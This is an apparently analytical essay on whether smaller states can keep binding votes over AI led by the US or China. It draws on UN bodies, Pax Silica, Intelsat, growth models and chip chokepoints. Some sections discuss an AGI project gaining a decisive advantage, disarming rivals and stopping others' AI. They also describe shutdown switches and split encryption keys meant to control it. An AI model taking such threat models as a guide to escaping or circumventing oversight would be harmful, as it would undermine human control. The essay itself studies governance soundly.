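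### The US and UN bodies on AI

The UN's new AI bodies give weaker states much less power than the Seabed Authority does. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance. The panel assesses research and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, so neither can tell a government or a company what to do. This is typical of international cooperation on AI. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes that cooperation as producing soft-law commitments that states negotiate and carry out.

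The US let the founding resolution pass without a vote, though it could easily have objected. At the same meeting it demanded a vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

The US did object six months later, in February 2026, when the Assembly came to appoint the panel's members. Its representative asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the US lost by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, The Republic reported. The defeat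 didn't oblige the US to change anything.

American officials have consistently opposed international governance of AI. In New Delhi that month, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI", and the administration's AI plan of July 2025 had opposed letting international bodies create governance frameworks. The US still endorsed the summit's declaration, along with China and more than 80 other countries and organisations, according to Outlook India's *New Delhi Declaration Marks Historic Global Push For Collaborative AI*. The declaration was non-binding, and Common Dreams had expected the US to stay out of it. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) describes continued US interest in working with like-minded countries.

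President Trump also ordered the US in January 2026 to withdraw from 66 international bodies, about half of them connected with the UN, and its departure from the World Health Organization took effect the same month. The order did not cover the IMF, the World Bank or the UN itself, where the US has some kind of veto. But it also did not cover the International Telecommunication Union, where the US has one vote like every other member, so vetoes can't fully explain which bodies were left out.

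#### Disagreement among the other states

Weaker states do not agree about what the UN should do either. The first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew nearly 170 states. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found little in their statements about where governments could deal with threats to peace and security. The EU, Australia and Uruguay stressed human rights, but the main bloc of developing countries did not mention them in its statement. Access to the technology was the only theme likely to produce commitments.

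In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. This time the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan joined the US in opposing the draft, mostly over procedure. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). A government that can't afford to send experts may have little to contribute even if it has a seat.

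### Pax Silica

The US has meanwhile been building groups of its own. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, began on 12 December 2025 with a declaration that Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain signed, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). By the summer it had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

At the second Pax Silica summit, on 25 June 2026, the US unveiled a separate Declaration on AI Opportunity. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), its signatories commit to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that they also agreed to expand access to computing power and explore exporting AI technology together. At the summit, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau dismissed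 the "myth" of global AI governance developing at the UN or in China's rival organisation (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

Thirty-five economies signed the Pax Silica declaration. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean mentions complaints that the initiative is non-binding, centred on the US, and inconsistent about whom it admits, since Canada and Mexico are missing. Any influence its members have comes from what they supply to the American AI industry, and would exist without the declaration.

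Supporting the UN panel has not kept governments out of Pax Silica. The European Commission signed the original Pax Silica Declaration for the EU on the day of the June summit (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), four months after EU members had voted for the panel. Joining both is sensible for a state that doesn't know which will matter. It also means that the isolated US vote against the panel in February did the US little harm, at least with Europe.

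### China's words and China's record

China presents itself as the defender of the UN's role. Xinhua reported that China's representative at the Global Dialogue, Jia Guide, said the UN should be the main channel for AI governance and that nobody should force countries to take sides when they choose AI products.

Ten days later, on 16 July 2026, China gained an organisation of its own when Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls it an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It started with 29 members, mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, and eight more soon joined. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai, but the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance, according to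 SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

China had described the project in 2025 as a "useful supplement" to the UN (Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025*). That description may be sincere, and the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. The project would also give China a convenient alternative if the UN ever adopted something China disliked. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, suggest that China gains diplomatically from supporting global rules even if much of that support is for show. China gives up very little at present by supporting the UN's AI bodies, since they can't bind China either.

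A better guide is China's response to an international ruling against it. In 2013 the Philippines challenged China's claims in the South China Sea through arbitration under the Law of the Sea Convention, which both countries had joined. China refused to take part. On 12 July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources within its "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the sea. The Convention makes such rulings final and binding, but China declared this one null and void. Its ships have continued to confront Philippine vessels in the disputed waters.

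The Philippines had a right to go to arbitration, not a vote in a joint decision. But Arvenia would also be relying on a powerful state's willingness to accept a result it had agreed in advance to accept. China's refusal did have a drawback for China. In 2023 the Philippines gave American forces access to four more military bases, partly in response to Chinese pressure at sea.

China sometimes complies with adverse rulings. In 2015 it abolished its quotas on rare earth exports after losing a WTO case over its restrictions on them. This is hard to reconcile with the broad claim by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which opposes AI agreements with China, that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses its power to avoid enforcement. The US rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling that it had acted unlawfully against Nicaragua. Both countries have been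 more willing to comply with rulings on trade than on security, and a dominant state would probably treat frontier AI as a security matter.

### Refusing a seat and breaking one

A state's refusal to give others a binding vote is weaker evidence that it would defy one than an actual act of defiance. Prussia had accepted the Diet's rules and fought a war when the vote went against it. The US never accepted the Seabed Authority's votes, and no government has a binding vote on American AI for the US to ignore. US conduct towards the UN panel suggests that Arvenia would find it hard to get a binding seat from the present administration, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a later administration would honour a seat that already existed.

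Refusal to join may even be a sign that seats matter. If a great power could ignore a binding vote without consequence, it would have little reason to spend years arguing over the Seabed Council's voting rules, or to stay out once it had largely won the argument. The US has also agreed to give others binding votes when it needed partners, as in the satellite organisation Intelsat. But a state may stay out simply because that is easiest and it expects to lose little by it.

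| Case | The stronger state's outside option | What a bypass cost it | What weaker states kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, 1850 | Poor, because Austria would fight with Russian support | It would have meant war, so Prussia gave way | The Confederation |
| Prussia, 1866 | Good, with Italy as an ally and France neutral | A short but risky war | Nothing for the annexed states, and later a shared blocking vote for the larger survivors |
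| US and the seabed | Poor while mining was unprofitable, better now | Legal uncertainty, with the full cost still unknown | Control over mining by other members |
| China and the 2016 ruling | Strong, because its ships were already there | Closer military ties between the Philippines and the US | A legal claim, and allies who support it |
| US and UN bodies on AI | Strong, with leading AI companies and its own group of partners | Very little so far | A forum and shared scientific advice |

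The two Prussian cases are the most useful comparison, because the state and the institution were the same and the rules had barely changed. The main differences were Prussia's strength and what other great powers would do if it defied Austria. The Diet's votes did little to restrain Prussia in either year. In 1850 it was mainly Austria's army and Russia's support for Austria that held Prussia back, and by 1866 Russia was friendly to Prussia.

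The seabed may turn out differently, because some of the obstacles to bypassing the institution come from the institution itself. The Convention bars its members from recognising mining claims made outside the Authority's system. A company with an American permit may still need ships, smelters and customers in countries that belong to the Authority. If those governments refuse its minerals, the permit will be worth much less, and weaker states' votes will have had some effect on a country that never joined. If the minerals sell as easily as any others, the US will have bypassed the Authority with almost no penalty.

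## Would a decisive AI advantage free its holder from needing other states?

Like a seabed mining company, a leading AI state depends on other countries. It needs their chip-making machines, factories, raw materials and buyers. But advanced AI could help it do without foreign suppliers by doing the work of the engineers who design the machines and run the factories. If the leading state no longer needed other countries, it would lose very little by bypassing a vote, and Arvenia's seat would depend on that state's laws and preferences.

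### The first AGI project as a world government

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider an extreme case in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). They argue that if the governing board of the first AGI project chooses the model specification, it will control that AGI and the project's later systems. The argument also depends on a large intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and so produces still better AI. The project might then soon have a decisive advantage, unless others quickly checked it. It might automate 99% of the economy, raise an army very fast, disarm its rivals without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. It could also give power back, for instance by publishing its models, but nobody could make it do so.

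How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts, and how far the project can manage without outsiders. MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim to know any of these, but they think nobody can yet rule out an intelligence explosion that is fast, long and concentrated in one project.

It also matters whether a company or a government runs the project. A company is unlikely to become a world government, because its own government starts with far more hard power and can take over the company. A government-led project has no such authority above it, but other countries could still demand copies of the model weights by threatening war or refusing to supply essential parts for making chips.

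That threat is weaker against a coalition that includes the whole chip supply chain. MacAskill and Hadshar favour a coalition of democracies, partly because several governments can stop one of them from turning the project into an autocracy. But such a coalition would help the Netherlands more than Arvenia, the invented country, because the Dutch would gain a vote inside the project while the states outside it would lose a supplier that might have taken their side.

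They would also make the first arrangement temporary and renegotiate it after a fixed number of years, since nobody yet knows how to design a good government for a world with AGI. This is dangerous for a weaker state because the renegotiation could come just after the leading state has stopped needing its partners. Arvenia should at least insist that the old votes stay in force until everyone agrees on new ones.

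### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might become dominant simply by growing faster than others, without attacking anyone or breaking any rules. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), setting aside military intervention. Today's leading economies grow roughly exponentially, so if two of them grow at the same rate, their relative size stays the same. AGI could change this by letting a country turn output into more labour, which would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

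Davidson's simplest version uses a hyperbolic equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time, and *k* is a constant, the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table gives an invented example with *k* = 0.0005, in which the leading state starts with 60% of world output and does not trade with the rest of the world.

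| Year | Leading state's output | Everyone else's output | Leading state's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The rest of the world becomes almost irrelevant even though its output nearly triples. The equation reaches infinity a few months later, so it can only describe the period before growth reaches physical limits.

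Trade makes it much harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade extensively grow as one economy. The US has about a quarter of world output, so if all the other countries formed a bloc, they would outgrow it. The leader therefore needs to start with more than half of world output, alone or with partners. The US and its allies together already have more than half. Davidson also thinks the US could reach that share alone, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the US to about 70%. Until then, its allies have leverage because they could join the other bloc.

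The equation treats output as a single quantity, but no country makes everything it needs. If the US stopped trading suddenly, it would have to recreate foreign products such as Dutch chip-making machines from scratch. Davidson doubts that this would stop a determined leader. If every country's output fell to a third, the US would still have the same share. It could also separate from other economies gradually and accept slower growth for a while. When an economy doubles every year or faster, dominance may seem worth a temporary loss.

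Davidson takes copying more seriously as an objection. Countries behind the frontier can adopt technologies that others discovered, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. They can train their own models on the answers of a model they rent, or take apart a robot they have bought. American companies would also want to sell abroad, because AI is most useful when combined with physical resources, and most of the world's workers and factories are outside the US. If German workers use American AI to build better robots in German factories, the robots will be in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop such copying. Such an effort might happen if a small group seized power, or if the US and its allies tried to leave authoritarian countries behind.

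Even a member of the winning bloc may not be safe. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or a binding commitment might prevent the second split. Arvenia would have good reason to worry about being among the 25, especially if its main contribution had been to help form the first majority.

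A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leading state used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A state that captured most of the rest would stay ahead even after others had copied its technology.

### RAND's simulations

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a more detailed model for RAND, an American research organisation. In Sytsma's terms, a leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead keeps reinforcing itself and the follower can't restore the balance in a relevant period of time. The model has two blocs and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI (*x*), how widely they use it (*z*), and the hardware they have to run it (*h*). All the gaps are logarithms of ratios, so zero means equality. In slightly simplified notation, the gaps change as follows:

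*x*′ = *φ* + *ax* + *βz*

*z*′ = *ξ* + *ρx* + *bz* − *τ* max(*z* − *h*, 0)

*h*′ = *ψ* + *μy* + *ch*

The terms *φ*, *ξ* and *ψ* represent the leader's head start, which fades after a few months or years. Wider use produces experience that improves the technology (*β*), better technology spreads faster (*ρ*), and a hardware shortage limits its use (*τ*). The leader spends part of its extra income, *y*, on hardware (*μ*). In every run *b* and *c* are negative, meaning that gaps in use and hardware shrink unless something else widens them. The most important number is *a*, which is negative if the follower catches up by copying and positive if better AI speeds up further AI progress, so that the technology gap widens on its own.

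A lead can grow even when *a* is negative. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if *βρ* is greater than *ab*. For example, if *a* and *b* are both −0.2, *ab* is 0.04. With *β* at 0.3, the gap widens if *ρ* is 0.2, because *βρ* is 0.06, but closes if *ρ* is 0.1, because *βρ* is 0.03. When hardware is scarce, the leader can stay ahead by using its higher income to buy more of it.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values, varying the length of the head start and how quickly investment responds. The blocs converged in 20% to 24% of runs, depending on those two settings. In 39% to 62%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the ratio to grow by about 26% a year. In the remaining runs, the gap was widening, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive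 *a*.

#### Why the percentages aren't probabilities

These shares depend heavily on how often Sytsma assumes self-reinforcing progress, which corresponds to a positive *a*. Sytsma draws *a* uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the draws are positive, but nobody has evidence that self-reinforcing progress is that likely. With a positive *a* and Sytsma's other ranges, the blocs never converge, so the range chosen for *a* rules out convergence in most runs before the simulation starts.

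The published counts allow a rough correction. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive *a*, and 1,942 of those (about 78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5%) did. Someone who thinks self-reinforcing progress has a 10% chance would therefore expect a hundredfold gap in about 13% of runs, compared with the 51% Sytsma found overall.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also a guess. To get it, Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader instead of spreading. If only an eighth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about half as high. Sytsma chose wide ranges to see which mechanisms matter under many assumptions, and warns against reading the results as a forecast.

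#### Acting after the gap has opened

The simulations are more useful for comparing responses. Sytsma took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap, stopped them when the leader was five times richer, and let the follower act. The most effective response, which Sytsma calls "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions on supply chains and new infrastructure. In its strong form, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 92.8% of the runs without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 11.5% of those with it. When it failed in the runs with self-reinforcing progress, it delayed the gap by little more than a year on average. A milder policy of limiting where the leader can sell and use its AI prevented the gap in 19.3% of the runs without self-reinforcing progress and 0.8% of those with it.

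The 92.8% comes from only about 80 runs, and the size of each policy's effect is an assumption. But the contrast makes sense, because denying the leader hardware does little to stop a process driven mainly by its own research. Acting earlier helps, and strong denial worked in about a quarter of the self-reinforcing runs when the follower started early enough.

If this is right, threats to withhold chips or markets protect a vote better before a large gap opens than afterwards. But Sytsma separates economic dominance from political control, and a leader 100 times richer than Arvenia might still need something that only a few foreign companies can make. The model can't represent that need well, because each bloc produces one all-purpose good and the model doesn't explicitly include trade in goods between blocs.

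### The company everyone needs

The obvious example of such a company is the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Inside each machine, a laser heats droplets of tin to 220,000 degrees Celsius, 50,000 times a second, to produce the light. ASML's engineers work alongside the machines at customers' factories because some maintenance skills come only from experience. ASML should therefore be better placed than any other supplier to protect its country's say over AI.

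In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tested this by interviewing former American and Dutch officials about a dispute over an older type of ASML machine. In October 2022, the US restricted its own companies' sales of chip-making equipment to China and pressed its allies to do the same. The Dutch agreed in January 2023 and introduced controls that June. That October, the US claimed authority over some additional ASML machines, and in 2024 the Dutch extended their own controls to match.

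The Dutch seemed to have some influence. American officials called the restrictions on their own companies a "down payment" on allied support, and ASML could keep shipping for months. China's share of ASML's sales doubled to 29% in 2023. But the two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked some of the export licences soon after Washington learned about them. None of the former American officials mentioned Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back. They mostly said they had wanted to work with allies instead of coercing them, and many regretted not going further.

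The Dutch position was weak because ASML also needs the US. The company makes its light source in San Diego, uses patents under an American licence, and relies on chips designed with American software. Washington can apply its export rules to foreign products made with American technology. A Dutch halt to deliveries would badly hurt both countries, and the US could retaliate in finance or defence as well.

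Officials have some reason to remember their own government as unconstrained. The dispute was also about Dutch sales to China. The Dutch never tried to stop deliveries to the US, so nobody knows how Washington would have responded. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI’s future* takes the opposite view, arguing that the balance of leverage would shift overnight if the Dutch signalled that their controls on China were conditional. This may underestimate how far American law reaches into ASML, but the article is right that the US wants Dutch help in holding back China. CEPA's *From Washington to Veldhoven* (2026) describes a roundtable at which industry leaders and policy experts discussed why cooperation with allies is essential to the American lead.

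Dylan concludes that a middle power, meaning a state with significant resources but far less power than the US or China, needs three things to have real leverage. It must control something the leading state can't easily replace. Cutting off the supply must hurt the leading state more than the middle power. And the middle power must be able to withstand retaliation long enough. ASML clearly gives the Netherlands only the first of these.

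#### Factories, markets and talent

Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, is in a similar position. According to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), TSMC's role is strategically valuable to Taiwan, but the company must cope with the risk of conflict with China. Taiwan would find it hard to refuse chips to the US because it relies on American support against an invasion.

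If Davidson is right that AI is most valuable when combined with other countries' workers and factories, an AI leader may need foreign customers for longer than it needs Dutch machines. Finke points out that a great power's reputation is worth more to it if it keeps gaining from trade with states that lack advanced AI, though whether it would keep gaining is uncertain. Companies' interests may also differ from their government's, so an American company might lobby hard to keep the German market even if its government were willing to lose it.

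The need for foreign talent is likely to disappear sooner, since AGI would by definition do most researchers' work. Talent and companies can also leave a country before AGI arrives. Chatham House calls Britain's failure to keep DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, a major strategic loss. A foreign company could also buy Arvenia's laboratory, and Arvenia's government would then have nothing to offer in exchange for a seat.

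### How large is the lead now?

For now, the US has a close rival in China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match earlier scores by the best closed models. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, it scored 55 on a widely used index, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

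Other estimates are larger. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private results may be a better guide to real ability. Finke assumes that China is about seven months behind the US.

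Analysts disagree about where the gap between American and Chinese AI is heading. In September, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted a researcher who called the American lead "narrow and fragile". In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described how export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers) could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

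None of these gaps looks like a decisive advantage today. But the same gap in months would matter more if progress sped up. If research ran four times as fast, the rate Sytsma assumes for automated software research, the leader would make as much progress in 93 days as it now makes in a year. Test scores also don't measure how many chips a country has to run its models, which matters for using them across an economy or an army.

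A close rival is useful to weaker states. While China is only months behind the US, the US has reason to keep its allies' help with export controls, and China has reason to court the same countries. Arvenia could also download a Chinese model and keep using it if the US cut off access to American models. It would still need chips to run the model, and the developer could decide not to release its next model for download.

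### What middle powers could withhold together

Several governments together could meet Dylan's conditions better than the Netherlands can alone. ASML's most advanced machines need mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. The Dutch or German government could already stop production by itself, but a joint cut-off would be harder to break. If the US forced the Dutch to resume deliveries, it would still have to pressure Berlin to release the German parts. If Taiwan joined, the US might also lose its main source of finished chips.

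The governments would still have to agree on when to use this power. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the US or China on its own, but that middle powers can preserve some freedom of choice by working together. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) similarly recommends small partnerships between countries with complementary strengths. Chatham House is more cautious, and thinks pooling resources makes it harder to isolate or coerce a single member but does not by itself make the group independent. European governments, for example, talk about sovereignty while relying overwhelmingly on American cloud services and frontier models.

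The leading state can also reward countries for staying out of such a group. The United Arab Emirates used its money and energy to obtain American data centres and access to advanced models. Chatham House describes the country as a valued partner, but one that would be vulnerable if relations soured. Washington may also make it harder for countries to deal with both America and China. Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) describes a draft American letter, seen by Reuters, warning members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing".

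Some countries have a different kind of leverage, because rivals may need a third party they both trust. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that the US and China can't credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises. States with technical skill and good relations with both, such as South Korea, Singapore and India, could certify systems and carry out audits for them. The leading state could not easily replace this service with better AI, because its rival would not trust an audit by the leading state's model. But the leading state would need the service only while it wanted an agreement with that rival, and a state with a decisive advantage might not want one.

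Arvenia has no indispensable company and may not be a trusted auditor, so it would depend on others to defend its seat. The Dutch and Germans would probably not risk a trade war over Arvenia's vote alone, but they might if the leading state's attack on that vote also threatened their own. This is another reason for Arvenia to want the same rule to protect every member.

### Whether a cut-off would work in time

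Even if suppliers unite, they may act too late, because stopping deliveries of chip-making machines doesn't disable the chips a state already has. Suppose the leading state has enough chips and working factories that a cut-off would take two years to hurt it. The table uses invented numbers to show how the threat of a cut-off then depends on two other periods.

| Time until the leading state has a decisive advantage | Time it needs to replace the supplies | Effect of a cut-off that starts now |
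|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6 years | It hurts from the third year to the sixth |
| 1 year | 6 years | It comes too late |
| 10 years | 18 months | It never hurts |

In the first case, the leading state has good reason to honour a vote that matters to its suppliers, because bypassing it could mean four years of shortages. In the second, it still depends completely on its suppliers, but this doesn't help them. In the third, the leading state has become good enough at building factories to do without its partners, even though there has been no sudden leap in AI.

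Gradual self-sufficiency at least gives other states some warning, because they can see new chip factories being built. Arvenia might then have the three years it needs to reopen its laboratory before its partners lose their leverage. A fast intelligence explosion inside existing data centres might be over before anyone outside was sure it had begun.

To stop a fast shift, suppliers would therefore have to act before the leading state had broken any promise. Few governments would find it easy to explain at home why they were accepting heavy losses, and perhaps retaliation, to punish a state that had so far honoured every vote. A threat that works within hours is more useful because suppliers can wait until the leading state breaks the rules, but it requires control over something the AI needs every day, such as electricity or a data centre on another state's territory.

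## Can a say over AI be built so that the leading state cannot ignore it?

The most detailed plan for giving other states a lasting say over AI is modelled on Intelsat, the 1960s organisation that owned and ran the first worldwide satellite communications system. The US could have built the satellites alone, but it gave its allies votes over them.

### Votes over satellites

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the US government wanted partners. It was losing the space race and wanted a quick success that would also win over developing countries. It feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries. It also needed other governments' consent, because an international body in which each country had one vote decided which radio frequencies satellites could use, and because foreign countries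 had to build ground stations or allow others to build them.

Intelsat's interim agreements of 1964 gave members votes in proportion to their expected use of the satellite system. The US started with 60.1%, and a cap on new members' votes meant its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. The European members had about 31.4%, while Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so the Europeans could block any of these decisions if they all refused.

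However, the extra votes needed for decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and satellites fell to 8.5% after 60 days, exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan could supply. A united Europe could therefore delay these decisions for two months but not veto them. The US had insisted on bringing those three countries into the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans.

Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%, however much the US used the system, and ended the management role of the American company Comsat after a transition. The US had promised this renegotiation in 1964 in return for a fast deal on good terms. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the US was giving up influence it expected to lose anyway. Forethought accepts that the US may be less willing to make that trade over AI if it expects its dominance to grow.

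### How decisions moved away from Intelsat

The 1973 agreements required a member that wanted a separate international satellite system to consult the others about economic harm to Intelsat, but the members' findings were only recommendations. In November 1984 President Reagan declared that competing systems were in the national interest, and American regulators began approving them the following year. PanAmSat, a private American rival, launched its first satellite in 1988. By then European and Arab countries had set up regional systems, so the US was not the only member with systems outside Intelsat.

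In 2000 Congress passed a law that threatened to restrict Intelsat's business in the American market unless it privatised, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Forethought attributes the privatisation largely to competition and to the end of the Cold War, which made winning over developing countries less important to the US. A small intergovernmental body, in which each member has one vote, still supervises the company's public service duties, but the members no longer decide which satellites to build.

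Intelsat's allied members had a real say for many years, which is a better record than most realists would predict. They lost it gradually as the US and others found alternatives. The allies' votes gave them no control over satellites that Intelsat didn't own, so no one had to seize Intelsat's satellites to get around them.

### Counting the votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's Forethought plan, "Intelsat for AGI", proposes a US-led AGI project in which votes depend on equity. The US would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be for countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Companies could buy shares but not vote, so every share they bought would increase the US proportion of the votes.

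| Who owns the shares outside the founding group? | American share of the votes |
|---|---|
| Countries own all 33%, and all of them vote | 52.0% |
| Companies own 23%, and countries in good standing vote | 67.5% |
| Companies own 23%, and countries in good standing don't vote | 77.6% |

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. If countries owned all the shares, the US would need nearly 15 more percentage points, and the eight other founders together could barely supply them, for a total of 67%. If companies bought the whole 23%, the US would have two-thirds by itself. It might also start with two-thirds, because the project would sell these shares in stages and unsold shares might not count.

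The only remaining restraint would be the rule that six of the nine founders must also agree. MacAskill's summary of the plan includes this rule, but the attached draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission may be an oversight, since MacAskill calls the note a work in progress. But the draft treats amending the treaty as a major decision, so as drafted it could let the US rewrite all the other rules alone.

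Arvenia would not be a founder. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so a country that only stayed in good standing might have no vote. If Arvenia did have a vote and shared the 10% with 190 countries, its population of 10 million would give it about 0.03% of all votes. Its protection would come from four of the eight other founders objecting to the same things it did. But the draft says the model specification should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country, which would help Arvenia even if it had no say in the wording.

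### Split keys, switches and foreign data centres

MacAskill also tries to make American defection physically difficult. Half of the project's computing power would be in founding countries other than the US. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to shutdown switches. The project would encrypt and divide the model weights so that unlocking them would require at least two-thirds of the founders.

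One standard way to do this is to divide the encryption key. Suppose the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Two people who each know a different point on the line can work out the key, but one person alone learns nothing about it, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. With a curve that takes six points to fix, six of the nine founders must combine their points to recover the key. American agents who stole the encrypted files would still need five other governments' parts of the key to read them.

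Splitting the key protects models best in storage, because a model normally has to be decrypted to run. Once the founders had approved its use, American data centres would hold working copies, and a government that seized the buildings might be able to extract one. The other founders would hold eight of the nine parts of the key, so six of them could unlock the model without the US and keep running it in their own data centres. This would make an American seizure less rewarding, but the US might refuse to sign for that reason.

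Shutdown switches are meant to protect the running copies. A switch that stops the machines only on command is fairly weak, because engineers who control the building can look for the wire and cut it. A safer design would stop the machines unless they regularly received permission to continue.

The founders would also have to decide how many of them must agree to stop the machines. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of giving the order by mistake or because someone has broken into its systems. If any founder could stop the project alone, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be almost 9% a year. If four had to act together, it would be about one in a million. These figures assume the failures are independent, which may be too optimistic, since one spy agency could break into several governments. Four founders can also block a major decision, so those who blocked one could stop the machines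 if their vote were ignored.

After a seizure, the US would still have half the computing power, while the other eight would average about 6% each. The foreign data centres would be a serious counterweight only if those eight kept working together.

None of these devices stops the leading state from using the same engineers to train a new model on other chips. MacAskill's draft bars members from training models above a certain size outside the project without its approval, but the other founders could enforce that rule only if they knew where the chips were.

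### A treaty that gives the votes to the strongest

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* deals with secret training much more thoroughly, because it aims to stop everybody from building superintelligence. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

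The draft makes little attempt to share control, on the grounds that decision-making power should reflect geopolitical realities. The US and China are at first the only members of its Executive Council. Both must agree to any change in the agreement, and either can veto the decisions of its technical body. Other members can suggest amendments, and the Council can invite them to its discussions, but they can't vote. If Arvenia wanted to train a model with more than a hundredth of the maximum computing power, it would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

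This design is realist because each Council member can retaliate if the other ignores its veto, so the power that earned the seats also backs them. The arrangement could still be good for Arvenia, which might be safer under a working ceiling on training, even without a vote, than if it had a vote but training had no limit. A ceiling would slow the leading state's advance, and Chadefaux's argument about limiting future power suggests that a declining state should bargain for such a limit.

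But it would depend completely on the US and China continuing to want the ceiling, and they could agree between themselves to raise it. Arvenia could ask for a surprise inspection of an American site, but the Council approves inspections by consensus, so the US could refuse. The US and China would also watch each other with their own intelligence services, which Arvenia can't do on anything like the same scale.

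### Rules inside the chips

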